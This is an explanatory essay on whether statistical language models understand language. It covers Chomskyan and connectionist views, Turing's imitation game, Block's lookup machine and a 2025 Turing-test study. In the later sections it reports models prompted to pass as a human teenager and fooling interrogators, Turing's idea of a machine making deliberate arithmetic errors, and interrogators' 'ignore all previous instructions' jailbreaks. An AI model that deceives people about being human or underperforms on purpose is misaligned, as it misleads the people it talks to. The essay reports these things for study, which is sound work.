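# Do statistical language models understand language or only model its form? The debate between Chomskyan and connectionist views

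## What does it mean to say that a language model understands, or only models form?

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. The best-known ones today are very large neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by numerical weights. They learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. They write fluent prose and hold long conversations, and their success has reopened an old dispute in linguistics and philosophy. One side follows the American linguist Noam Chomsky and holds that such a system captures the outward form of language but misses what a human speaker knows. The other comes from connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units, and holds that a learner can acquire the language itself from patterns of use. Much of the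 dispute is about what the machines do, but some of it is about the words "know", "mean" and "understand", which people use in several senses, often within one argument.

### Predicting the next word

During training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (The items are "tokens", which may be whole words or pieces of words; "word" will do here.) The training program compares this forecast with the word that did come next and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the same word would get a higher probability another time. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

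$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ and the bar means "given the words before it". Each term in the sum is the surprisal of one word. It is close to zero if the network gave the actual word a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". After "cabinet", a half-trained network gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" only 0.05. The next word is "are", which adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Later in training, the network gives "are" a probability of 0.60, and the loss for that word drops to about 0.5. The formula has no terms for grammar or the objects the words describe. Yet a network that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would keep incurring a higher loss on sentences like this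 one, so training pushes it towards something better.

A language model produces text by picking a likely next word, appending it, feeding the longer sequence back in and repeating. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already experimenting with predicting letters in English text (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Next-word prediction is still the standard way to begin training, according to *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to it.

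### What comes after prediction

This first stage produces a base model, which is awkward to talk to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, notes that a base model given a quiz question may continue with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in runs in its training text. So developers train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it instructions paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and produces scores that developers use to train the model. A newer method replaces the second network with a program that checks the outcome. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the usual examples of matching the answer to a maths problem and running a piece of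 code. Many current systems also take in images.

These stages matter for any argument that begins "a system trained on text". An argument that exposure to word sequences cannot supply some ingredient of understanding applies directly to a base model, which has been trained on nothing else. It needs further steps before it applies to a system whose weights also reflect what people preferred, whether programs ran and what photographs look like. Someone might reply that a preference score is one more number, and that no number connects a word with a thing, but that is an additional argument that needs its own support.

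The later training also changes what a tester will find. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that a base model's surprisal already separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but the model seems unable to say which is which when asked. The ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical separately from whether it makes sense appears to emerge with fine-tuning, even on small sets of instructions that contain no grammaticality judgements. Lupyan's tests of this are preliminary. If they hold up, a critic who tests a base model and a defender who tests a chatbot can both report accurate results that seem to contradict each other.

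Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a related mistake the "redescription fallacy". People commit it when they infer that a finished system only predicts words because its training minimised prediction error. This ignores the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped the system as a full description of it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, offer a human parallel. People learn language from sound, but nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. These points show only that the inference is invalid. A network might still have lowered its loss through shallow tricks, and researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

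### The two parties

Chomsky's programme, generative grammar, treats a language as something a person knows. Speakers can produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences, so their knowledge has to be a finite system with unlimited output. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) defines a generative grammar as an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each sentence. Speakers need not be aware of the rules and may describe them wrongly. The structures are hierarchical. For example, "the keys to the cabinet" is a unit with "keys" at its head, and the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is nearer. In Chomsky's view, children master such a system with the help of universal grammar, an inborn endowment that limits the languages humans can acquire. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) restates the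 position, arguing that language models analyse flattened strings of words, whereas the mind recursively builds hierarchical structures, which determine meaning.

Connectionists start from the learner, a network that begins without rules of grammar and adjusts its connections through experience. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, trace today's systems to the connectionist models of the 1980s. This approach fits naturally with the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed it in 1954, and J. R. Firth supplied the slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Lupyan's modern version, stated with little hedging, is that a general-purpose network can learn a language if it has a simple rule for reducing prediction error, the capacity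 to link words that are far apart, and a large record of language use.

Harris was also Chomsky's mentor. He belonged to a school that worked from corpora, records of what people had said or written. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* presents Chomsky's turn towards the study of linguistic knowledge, much of it unconscious, as a departure from that school. The two lines of thought have been closely related from the beginning, and they can still be combined. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) argues that a neural network can embody a theory of formal structure just as well as a theory of usage, for instance if researchers predispose it towards certain structures and it then learns from less text. So a network's success in learning something does not show how much structure a learner needs at the start.

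### Form, meaning and competence

Form is the observable side of language: sounds, letters, words and their order. Meaning is what expressions convey. Some philosophers locate it in reference, such as the link between the name "Napoleon" and the man. Others locate it in what a speaker intends a hearer to grasp, or in how a community uses an expression. If meaning is use, then a large corpus is a record of meaning, and a model that has mastered it may have missed little. If meaning is reference or intention, the corpus contains only traces of it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller started from this second view in their 2020 argument that form alone cannot teach meaning.

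Chomsky distinguishes competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use it on a given occasion. *Aspects* describes the competence of an ideal speaker-listener in a uniform community, unaffected by distraction or limited memory. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it gives only indirect evidence of competence. A model trained on web pages and transcripts learns from performance, and Chomskyans and connectionists disagree about whether it can acquire competence that way.

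Psychologists use the same two words more loosely. Performance is how a subject does on a test, and competence is the ability the test should reveal. Millière and Buckner point out that the evidence can mislead in both directions. A model may pass because the test items, or something very like them, were in its training text. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as a person who knows the answer may stumble over the wording of the question.

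### Four questions that come apart

Writers on both sides tend to move between four questions as if an answer to one were an answer to the rest:

- Does the model know the grammar of the language?
- Do its words mean anything to it?
- Does it learn as people do?
- Does it explain human language?

The ability to use grammar can be separate from the ability to understand meaning. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes models that were sensitive to the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble with the inference it supports. When told that the syntax is better, they did not reliably conclude that the semantics is better too. Those models are several generations old, so the case illustrates a possibility but is weak evidence about current systems. A similar split occurs in people with semantic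 dementia, a degenerative brain disease. They can go on speaking while they lose knowledge such as the fact that pumpkins are typically orange, and the loss appears with pictures as well as words.

A model could also have faultless grammar but have acquired it in a way that no child could. Meta trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 2 trillion tokens, according to Ladyman and Nefdt. The BabyLM competition, which is for models trained on child-sized amounts of language, limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words, a range meant to match what a ten-year-old has heard. Even the larger limit is less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 2's training data. Conversely, a small network could conceivably learn exactly as a two-year-old does, errors included, and never get beyond a two-year-old's grammar.

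Ladyman and Nefdt point out that many good scientific models predict without revealing a mechanism. Tycho Brahe's astronomy, in which the Sun circles the Earth, fitted the observations as well as Copernicus's did. A language model might likewise predict every judgement that English speakers make without explaining why human languages are the way they are. Ladyman and Nefdt still count language models as good models of certain aspects of language, because reliable prediction of new cases suggests that a model has captured what is possible in a language as well as what has occurred. By contrast, a correct generative grammar would explain a great deal about English but could not hold a conversation. Chomsky insisted that such a grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer.

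Once these questions are separated, some well-known arguments support less than they seem to. Bolhuis and colleagues compare the 70 megawatts that a data centre in Memphis reportedly needs with the roughly 20 watts that a human brain uses. The contrast is relevant to whether machines process language as people do, but it is not evidence for or against hierarchical structure in a trained network. Their conclusion that the models are "useless for linguistics" needs the further premise that a system so unlike a child cannot teach us anything about language, which their opponents reject.

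Lupyan goes too far in the other direction. "What counts is use!" he writes, and if a model uses language proficiently without conforming to minimalist syntax, a recent form of Chomsky's theory, then "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". Proficient use is strong evidence that a system has learned the grammar in some form. But minimalist syntax is a theory about human minds, so a machine that doesn't conform to it shows only that there is another way to use language proficiently. Proficient use also shows that a model understands meaning, but only to readers who already think that meaning is use.

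### What understanding might require

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues in psychology, philosophy and computer science, proposes putting every claim about understanding in the form "S understands T" and specifying both S and T. The question "Do language models understand language?" leaves both vague. S could be the whole class of such networks (which the review calls a "base system", different from a base model), one finished model, that model with access to the web, or the model together with the person prompting it. T could be English syntax or the meanings of words.

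Their main example involves two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the distance stored in a table of observations, while EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the items right and EQUATION gets 76%. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists in test performance will say that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Someone who treats performance as indirect evidence of something inside the program will prefer EQUATION, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. They agree on all the facts about the programs but disagree about whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it.

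Chen and colleagues call these the ability-based and model-based accounts, and they allow for two extra requirements, a suitable history and subjective experience. Most of the requirements people set for understanding in language models fit this scheme.

The least demanding requirement is reliable use, which means that someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts. This idea derives from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and Turing's test relies on a similar standard for intelligence. LOOK-UP may fail even this requirement, because it cannot answer for any time missing from its table, and a tester may reasonably count new cases as part of the ability.

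Inference is a more demanding criterion for understanding. Someone who understands a sentence can say what follows from it and what would be different if it were false. One can treat this as a further ability, or as a requirement that the system contain something that mirrors how the facts depend on one another. To test for the second, researchers have to look inside the network. Chen and colleagues warn that the available methods can be unreliable, and that an inner representation with no effect on behaviour would hardly count as understanding.

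On an influential account of reference, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to him, and philosophers dispute whether a model joins the chain by learning from what those speakers wrote. Chen and colleagues illustrate how much history could matter with an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, over many sessions. The system has never met another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If the system understands Alex but not Alex B., no test of its behaviour or inspection of its weights will reveal the difference. Some critics also appeal to communicative intent. They argue that words connect with the world because somebody intends to communicate something with them, and that a language model means nothing by its output.

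The last candidate is conscious experience. In an example the review takes from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. She means that her daughter has not experienced love, not that she doesn't know the word. Chen and colleagues suspect that experience is more likely a cause of such understanding than a part of it, and they note that there is no accepted way to measure experience.

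How reasonable each demand is depends on T. For English syntax, reliable use on new sentences is close to all one could ask, and it would be odd to require an experience of subject-verb agreement. It is more reasonable to require some link to strawberries for "strawberry", and experience for grief. The same system could therefore understand English syntax, be a doubtful case for "strawberry" and fail for grief. Chen and colleagues let the choice of account depend on the purpose, with performance mattering most in a tool and history or experience mattering more in a companion. This will not satisfy people who think the ordinary word "understand" already carries one of these requirements, and they can fairly say that they are making a claim about understanding, not picking a definition.

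### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues draw a different distinction, between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of a language right. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to do things with language in the world, and it draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a story and a sense of what other people are thinking. "Water!" is a simple word, but the hearer has to work out by other means whether it comes from a thirsty man in a desert or from a hiker warning a friend about a hidden stream. Mahowald and colleagues acknowledge that they use "competence" more broadly than Chomsky does.

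Mahowald and colleagues' division between formal and functional competence only loosely matches the one between form and meaning. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper that calls for nuance in these debates, sets it beside Bender and Koller's contrast as a similar opposition. But Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way they combine in sentences, as part of formal competence. They class general conceptual knowledge, which a person can also apply to a picture, as functional. On their view, a model with full formal competence would already have some competence with meaning.

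Mahowald and colleagues draw their evidence from the brain. Brain scans show that a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or listen to music. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, may still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. From this evidence, Mahowald and colleagues identify two fallacies: that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, and that whatever is bad at thought must be a bad model of language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that a separation between language and thought in damaged adult brains does not show that the two develop separately in a child. This objection fairly limits what can be concluded from the brain evidence, but both inferences would be fallacious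 even without that evidence.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether the same division exists inside language models, using five models and ten tasks, five formal and five functional. For each task, the researchers isolated a "circuit", a small part of the network that can do the task when everything else is disabled. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional ones, but the formal circuits also overlapped little with each other, so there was no single language region of the kind described in the brain. However, when the researchers used the circuit for one task to perform another, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The division therefore exists to some extent in these networks, but in a weaker form than the brain studies suggest.

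Mahowald and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction gives a model formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, which they found patchy in systems up to GPT-4. Their list of failures is now out of date. In 2026, Millière and Buckner wrote that leading models match or exceed people on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. The claim about prediction alone is harder to test, because developers added later stages of training, which Hanna and colleagues credit with the marked improvement in reasoning. Mahowald and Futrell wrote in 2026 that it is now hard to maintain that frontier models "do not understand language at all", even for someone who thinks they understand it differently from people.

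## Can Turing's question settle the matter?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing tried to avoid disputes over words like "think" by changing the question. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with "Can machines think?", and Turing first considers defining "machine" and "think" by how people normally use them. The answer would then have to come from a survey "such as a Gallup poll", which he calls absurd. Rather than offer a better definition, he replaces the question with one about a game, which he thinks is closely related and much less ambiguous.

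### The imitation game

The players are a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and exchanges typed messages with the other two to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for instance by describing his long hair, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Some readers have concluded that the machine must pretend to be a woman. Stuart Shieber, who edited a 2004 anthology on the test, thinks they misread an ambiguous sentence. *The Turing Test*, Abramson's review of the anthology, quotes strong evidence for Shieber's view from a BBC lecture Turing gave the year after the paper, in which he spoke simply of guessing whether the answers came from a man or a machine.

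The players type their answers, so the interrogator cannot see or hear them, and the questions can cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate in a chess ending, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, giving 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing does not mention the error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

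A machine therefore succeeds by resembling a person. Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose because this differs greatly from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing took success in the game to be sufficient but not necessary for thinking in the everyday sense, so the game is not a definition. In 1952 he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

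Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would get computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) to play so well that, after questioning the players for five minutes, a typical interrogator would tell them apart correctly at most 70 per cent of the time. The machine therefore has to fool the interrogator in only three games out of ten, while someone who guesses at random would be wrong in about five. In *The Turing Test*, another review of Shieber's anthology, Rapaport notes Shieber's point that this test is weaker than the one people usually have in mind. Turing later said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed the full test.

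### The examination about a sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if the only way to be sure that something thinks is to be that thing, then nobody can be sure that other people think either. People avoid this solipsism, he said, through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested that Jefferson would probably accept the imitation game as a test, because examiners already use a version of it with a single witness. They use this oral examination, called a viva voce, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

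In Turing's imagined examination, the witness has written a sonnet that opens with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The witness then agrees that Mr Pickwick, Charles Dickens's genial hero, in a way reminds one of Christmas. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and suggests that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness doubts that the examiner is serious, since "a winter's day" means a typical one rather than a special one like Christmas.

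The questions get harder to prepare for. The witness can rule out "spring" by counting syllables, which is a matter of form. "Winter" keeps the metre, so the witness has to know what winter suggests in a love poem. The question about Mr Pickwick is an argument with a silly conclusion, and the witness has to find the step that fails. A candidate who had memorised the poem and a commentary might be able to answer the first question, but the commentary would be unlikely to cover the last. Turing thought that if a machine kept up answers of this quality, Jefferson would stop calling it "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover things like playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

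The examination tests use and inference, not experience. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious but thought that nobody had to solve the mystery before answering his question. His claim that one must accept the test or become a solipsist is less secure. Someone can reject both, because people's answers are not the only reason for crediting them with feelings. They also have the same kind of body and brain as the person judging them, and had a similar childhood. The same answers from a machine are therefore weaker evidence of feeling. Turing's reply is convincing on whether a candidate understands a poem, since a teacher has little except answers to go by, but much less convincing on the emotions that Jefferson demanded.

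### A decision about a word

Turing also wrote that he believed the original question, "Can machines think?", was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Chomsky has quoted this remark for decades. A reader's comment reproduced in *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013), a critical blog post, summarises his reading in the book *Powers and Prospects* as the view that whether machines think is a matter of decision, not fact, like whether an aeroplane can fly. Chomsky gave the same answer about ChatGPT on the Practical Wisdom Podcast, in *ChatGPT, Universal Grammar and the Human Mind*. He said that such programs find statistical regularities that allow a fair guess at the next word, and asked, "Is that thinking? Does submarine swim? It's the same question." In his view, anyone who wants to call it swimming may do so. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* attributes the same comparison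 to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Chomsky is also not persuaded by John Searle's Chinese room, a well-known argument against machine understanding. He says that rooms don't think, as people use the word, and that extending it to things somewhat like people is "essentially terminology".

Chomsky argues against the game itself in a short essay, "Turing on the 'Imitation Game'", first published in Shieber's anthology. In the passages that Abramson quotes, he credits Turing with two useful aims, to build better machines and to gain insight into human intelligence. But he says success in the game "in itself tells us nothing" about the computations and representations in the brain. Simulation might help us study those, but a win would not show that it had. He is right about this, because a machine may win by any method. But his argument addresses whether a model explains human language,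 and leaves open whether the model understands any.

*Chomsky's misreading of Turing* objects that Chomsky treats the remark as if Turing thought the subject of thinking machines irrelevant. Turing plainly cared about it, and the post cites a letter he sent to friends "in distress". Turing's own text partly supports the objection. He rejects a Gallup poll as a way to settle the question, but right after calling the question meaningless, he predicts how opinion will change. By the end of the century, he says, people will be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He also says that nobody can completely abandon the original question, because opinions will differ on whether the game is a fair substitute for it. He then answers nine objections, which The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* describes as arguments against "his thesis that such a machine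 could be said to think".

If Turing had thought that whether machines can think was purely a question of usage, he would have had no reason to argue with Jefferson. It seems more likely that he found the question too vague, and expected that people who had seen machines converse well would have good grounds for applying the word "think" to them. But the blog post also calls Chomsky's interpretation deliberately misleading, which is unfair, since Chomsky set out Turing's two research aims in print.

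Whatever Turing meant, the submarine comparison works because engineers know how submarines move, so the only dispute left is whether to call it swimming. Even that has an answer if, as Nintil replies, "swimming" usually means moving parts of the body to get through water. Much less is settled about language models. When a network continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are", it may or may not have represented the phrase as a unit headed by "keys". Deciding how to use the word "understand" won't settle whether it did, and many people would want to know that before deciding.

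### Descartes's test for other minds

Chomsky does not object to testing for minds in itself. He regards the tests that René Descartes and his followers proposed in the seventeenth century as real science, because they were meant to discover whether a creature has a certain property, much as litmus paper shows whether a liquid is acid. *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* retells the problem from Descartes's *Discourse on Method* (1637) of how an observer could tell a human body from a mechanical one with the same muscles, veins and movements. Descartes gave "two most certain tests", one of which was language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* mentions another anticipation of Turing, in the 1668 writings of the Cartesian de Cordemoy. A foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008) suggests that Turing may have borrowed the idea from Descartes.

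Descartes's language test rests on what Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use. Pulman (2018), in *Language, Learning, and Creativity*, gives Chomsky's three-part definition. Language use is unbounded. It is also free from the control of stimuli, so a woman who sees rain may mention the rain, her brother's wedding or nothing at all. Finally, it is not random, because what people say is normally appropriate to the situation. In *The Galilean Challenge*, Chomsky puts the Cartesian contrast by saying that a machine may be impelled to act in a certain way but cannot be inclined to, whereas human beings are often inclined to act without being impelled.

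Generative grammar does not explain this ability, and Chomsky has never said that it does. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, Chomsky (2007) writes that linguists are slowly coming to understand the mechanisms that make the creative use of language possible, but that he finds nothing very informative to say about the use itself. A grammar does not explain why a speaker chose one sentence over another. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he adds that science deals with events that are determined or random and has no account of voluntary action, so the creative use of language may be a permanent mystery.

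Language models pose a problem for this test because they can say an unbounded number of things, and in ordinary conversation most of what they say is appropriate. A Cartesian can still object that they lack freedom. A model computes probabilities and picks each word by a random draw, which is precisely the mixture of determined and random that Chomsky contrasts with free action. But this objection concerns the mechanism, and an interrogator who has only the transcript sees varied, fitting replies and cannot tell whether the speaker was impelled or inclined to give them. Either the model has a mind, which Chomsky would not accept, or something without a mind can pass the test. Descartes made a bold empirical prediction that no mere mechanism could use language in the way people do, and for ordinary conversation it has turned out to be wrong.

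Chomsky attributes the models' fluency to "high-tech plagiarism" of the material they have scanned. If he is right, a good answer may be better evidence about the people who wrote that material than about the machine.

### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block had worked out an extreme case of this in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He first makes the test harder to attack by removing the human judge, because people are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum found this with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block then considers the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". He says "capacity" so that the definition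 also covers an intelligent person who is paralysed or who prefers to look stupid. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. Suppose a very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the result on tape for a machine to search. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C. It can continue this way for the whole hour.

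Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand and it only looks them up. It resembles LOOK-UP, the program that predicts falling objects from a table, except that Block's table has no gaps, so no question asked within the hour can expose it. He takes the example to establish psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The doctrine doesn't require a machine to work as people do, and Block would accept Martians with quite different mental machinery as intelligent. He claims only that the kind of processing in his machine isn't enough for intelligence.

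According to Rapaport, Shieber sets out the usual argument that anything that passes the test is intelligent. Block attacks its weak premise, that if behaviour can reveal intelligence, then anything whose behaviour is indistinguishable from an intelligent agent's must be intelligent too. Turing's dilemma for Jefferson relied on a similar premise, and Block's view offers a way out of it. One can take good answers as evidence of thought in nearly every case and still withdraw that judgement after learning how the answers were produced.

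A critic might say that Block is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the example of a man named Jones who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, until someone notices that he is copying each one's moves on the other's board. We can then take back our praise without redefining "intelligent", because our ordinary concept already allows that performance can mislead when it echoes somebody else's intelligence. Block also appeals to Hilary Putnam's idea that a thing can meet all the usual criteria for a kind and still turn out not to belong to it. This directly contradicts the submarine comparison, because if "intelligent" works this way, finding the tape inside the machine corrects a factual mistake.

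*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* holds that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious candidate for such a failing is ignorance of the news, since a tape made last year would contain nothing about this week's events. Block had already answered that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. His claim that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs is weaker. Shieber finds the notion vague, and Block concedes that he wishes he could say more about it.

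The machine in Block's example could also exist only in principle. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ different strings of just 100 words. Even if only one in $10^{300}$ made sense, the tape would have to hold $10^{100}$ strings, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. The example shows that sensible conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but not that it is poor evidence of intelligence. A system small enough to exist cannot store a reply to everything, so when it deals well with questions that nobody foresaw, it must be working the replies out somehow. James Moor defended a similar position in 1976, treating a pass on Turing's test as inductive evidence of intelligence rather than a definition of it.

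A language model is certainly not Block's machine. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, is far too small to hold the tape. Its replies might still be echoes in a looser sense, if it combines patterns that people thought of first. Block allowed that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, however clever its designers were. A conversation cannot fully reveal whether training has produced such mechanisms in a network.

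### Machines that pass

For decades, the question of what a pass would mean was hypothetical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, programs entered for the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's game, fell far short of Turing's forecast. In three-party games with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported a very different result in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

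The experiment's participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and, in a repeat of the experiment, 158 paid online workers from the Prolific platform. Each interrogator held two text conversations at once on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a machine, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the human. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and, as a check that interrogators were paying attention, ELIZA. All the language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the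 world. The software delayed each message to imitate reading and typing.

The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
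| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from a person, meaning that the share of games in which they judge it human is not significantly below 50 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama passed in both groups, and GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50 per cent in both. A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent, so interrogators evidently noticed some difference between it and the people it played against, and took that difference as a sign that it was human.

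Turing's own forecast sets a lower bar, since only 30 per cent of verdicts have to be wrong. GPT-4.5 and Llama passed it over all games even without the persona, a quarter of a century after the date he gave and with thousands of times the storage he allowed. But ELIZA came within three points of it among the online workers, which suggests that the bar is too low to mean much. Some people judged ELIZA to be human because they reasoned that an AI would never be so rude or sarcastic.

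Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions on knowledge and reasoning of the kind Turing had imagined. The most effective tactics were making a bizarre remark to see how the witness reacted and trying a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Interrogators most often cited linguistic style to explain their verdicts. A gap in the witness's knowledge was one of the cited reasons that best predicted a correct verdict.

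Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a system is and does not test intelligence directly. They deny that the models won by simple tricks alone, since in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. They are partly right, in that a model needs good grammar and a sense of what a remark calls for to play a bored teenager at all. But the persona also makes the task easier, because very short replies from someone who claims not to know much give an interrogator little to test, and the median game contained eight messages.

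The results also make it hard to treat the score as a measure of understanding. A prompt about slang and punctuation roughly doubled GPT-4.5's share of wins, though it is very unlikely to have improved the model's grasp of English by that much. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that matches key words and can't follow a story or answer a question about one. It would have done better than ELIZA if the score tracked understanding.

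Turing's oral examination is a better test for this purpose. The candidate can take it openly as a machine, without imitating a person, and the examiner can stay on one subject until memorised answers no longer suffice. The examination would need a new poem, because the training text almost certainly includes Sonnet 18, four centuries of commentary on it and Turing's own dialogue about Mr Pickwick.

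## Why did Chomsky hold that statistics of text cannot amount to knowledge of a language?

Chomsky began arguing against statistical models of language more than sixty years before ChatGPT appeared. He first made a technical argument about simple models that Shannon's theory of communication had made familiar. He later added a broader argument about what counts as an explanation in science. He was mostly right about the simple models, and much of the present dispute is about how far his conclusions apply to other models.

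Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) gives linguists the task of building a grammar, a device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and nothing else. As David Lightfoot remarks in his introduction to the second edition, the book contains nothing about grammars as systems in the mind, a connection Chomsky made explicit soon afterwards. In 1957 he was asking what "grammatical" means. He rejected "recorded by a linguist" because speakers constantly produce and understand new sentences, and "meaningful" because some nonsense is perfectly grammatical. He also argued that "grammatical" can't mean "probable".

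### Grammatical and probable

Chomsky compares two strings of words:

> Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
>
> Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers accept only the first as grammatical. They read it with normal sentence intonation, but read the second like a list, with a falling tone on each word. They also find the first easier to remember. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that nobody had ever used either string, or any part of one, in English discourse, so a statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds. He makes the same point with the words "I saw a fragile". A speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" come next, but knows at once that only "whale" is grammatical there. Saying that the first string might turn up in some far-fetched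 context and the second never would does not help, because a theory of grammar should explain exactly that difference.

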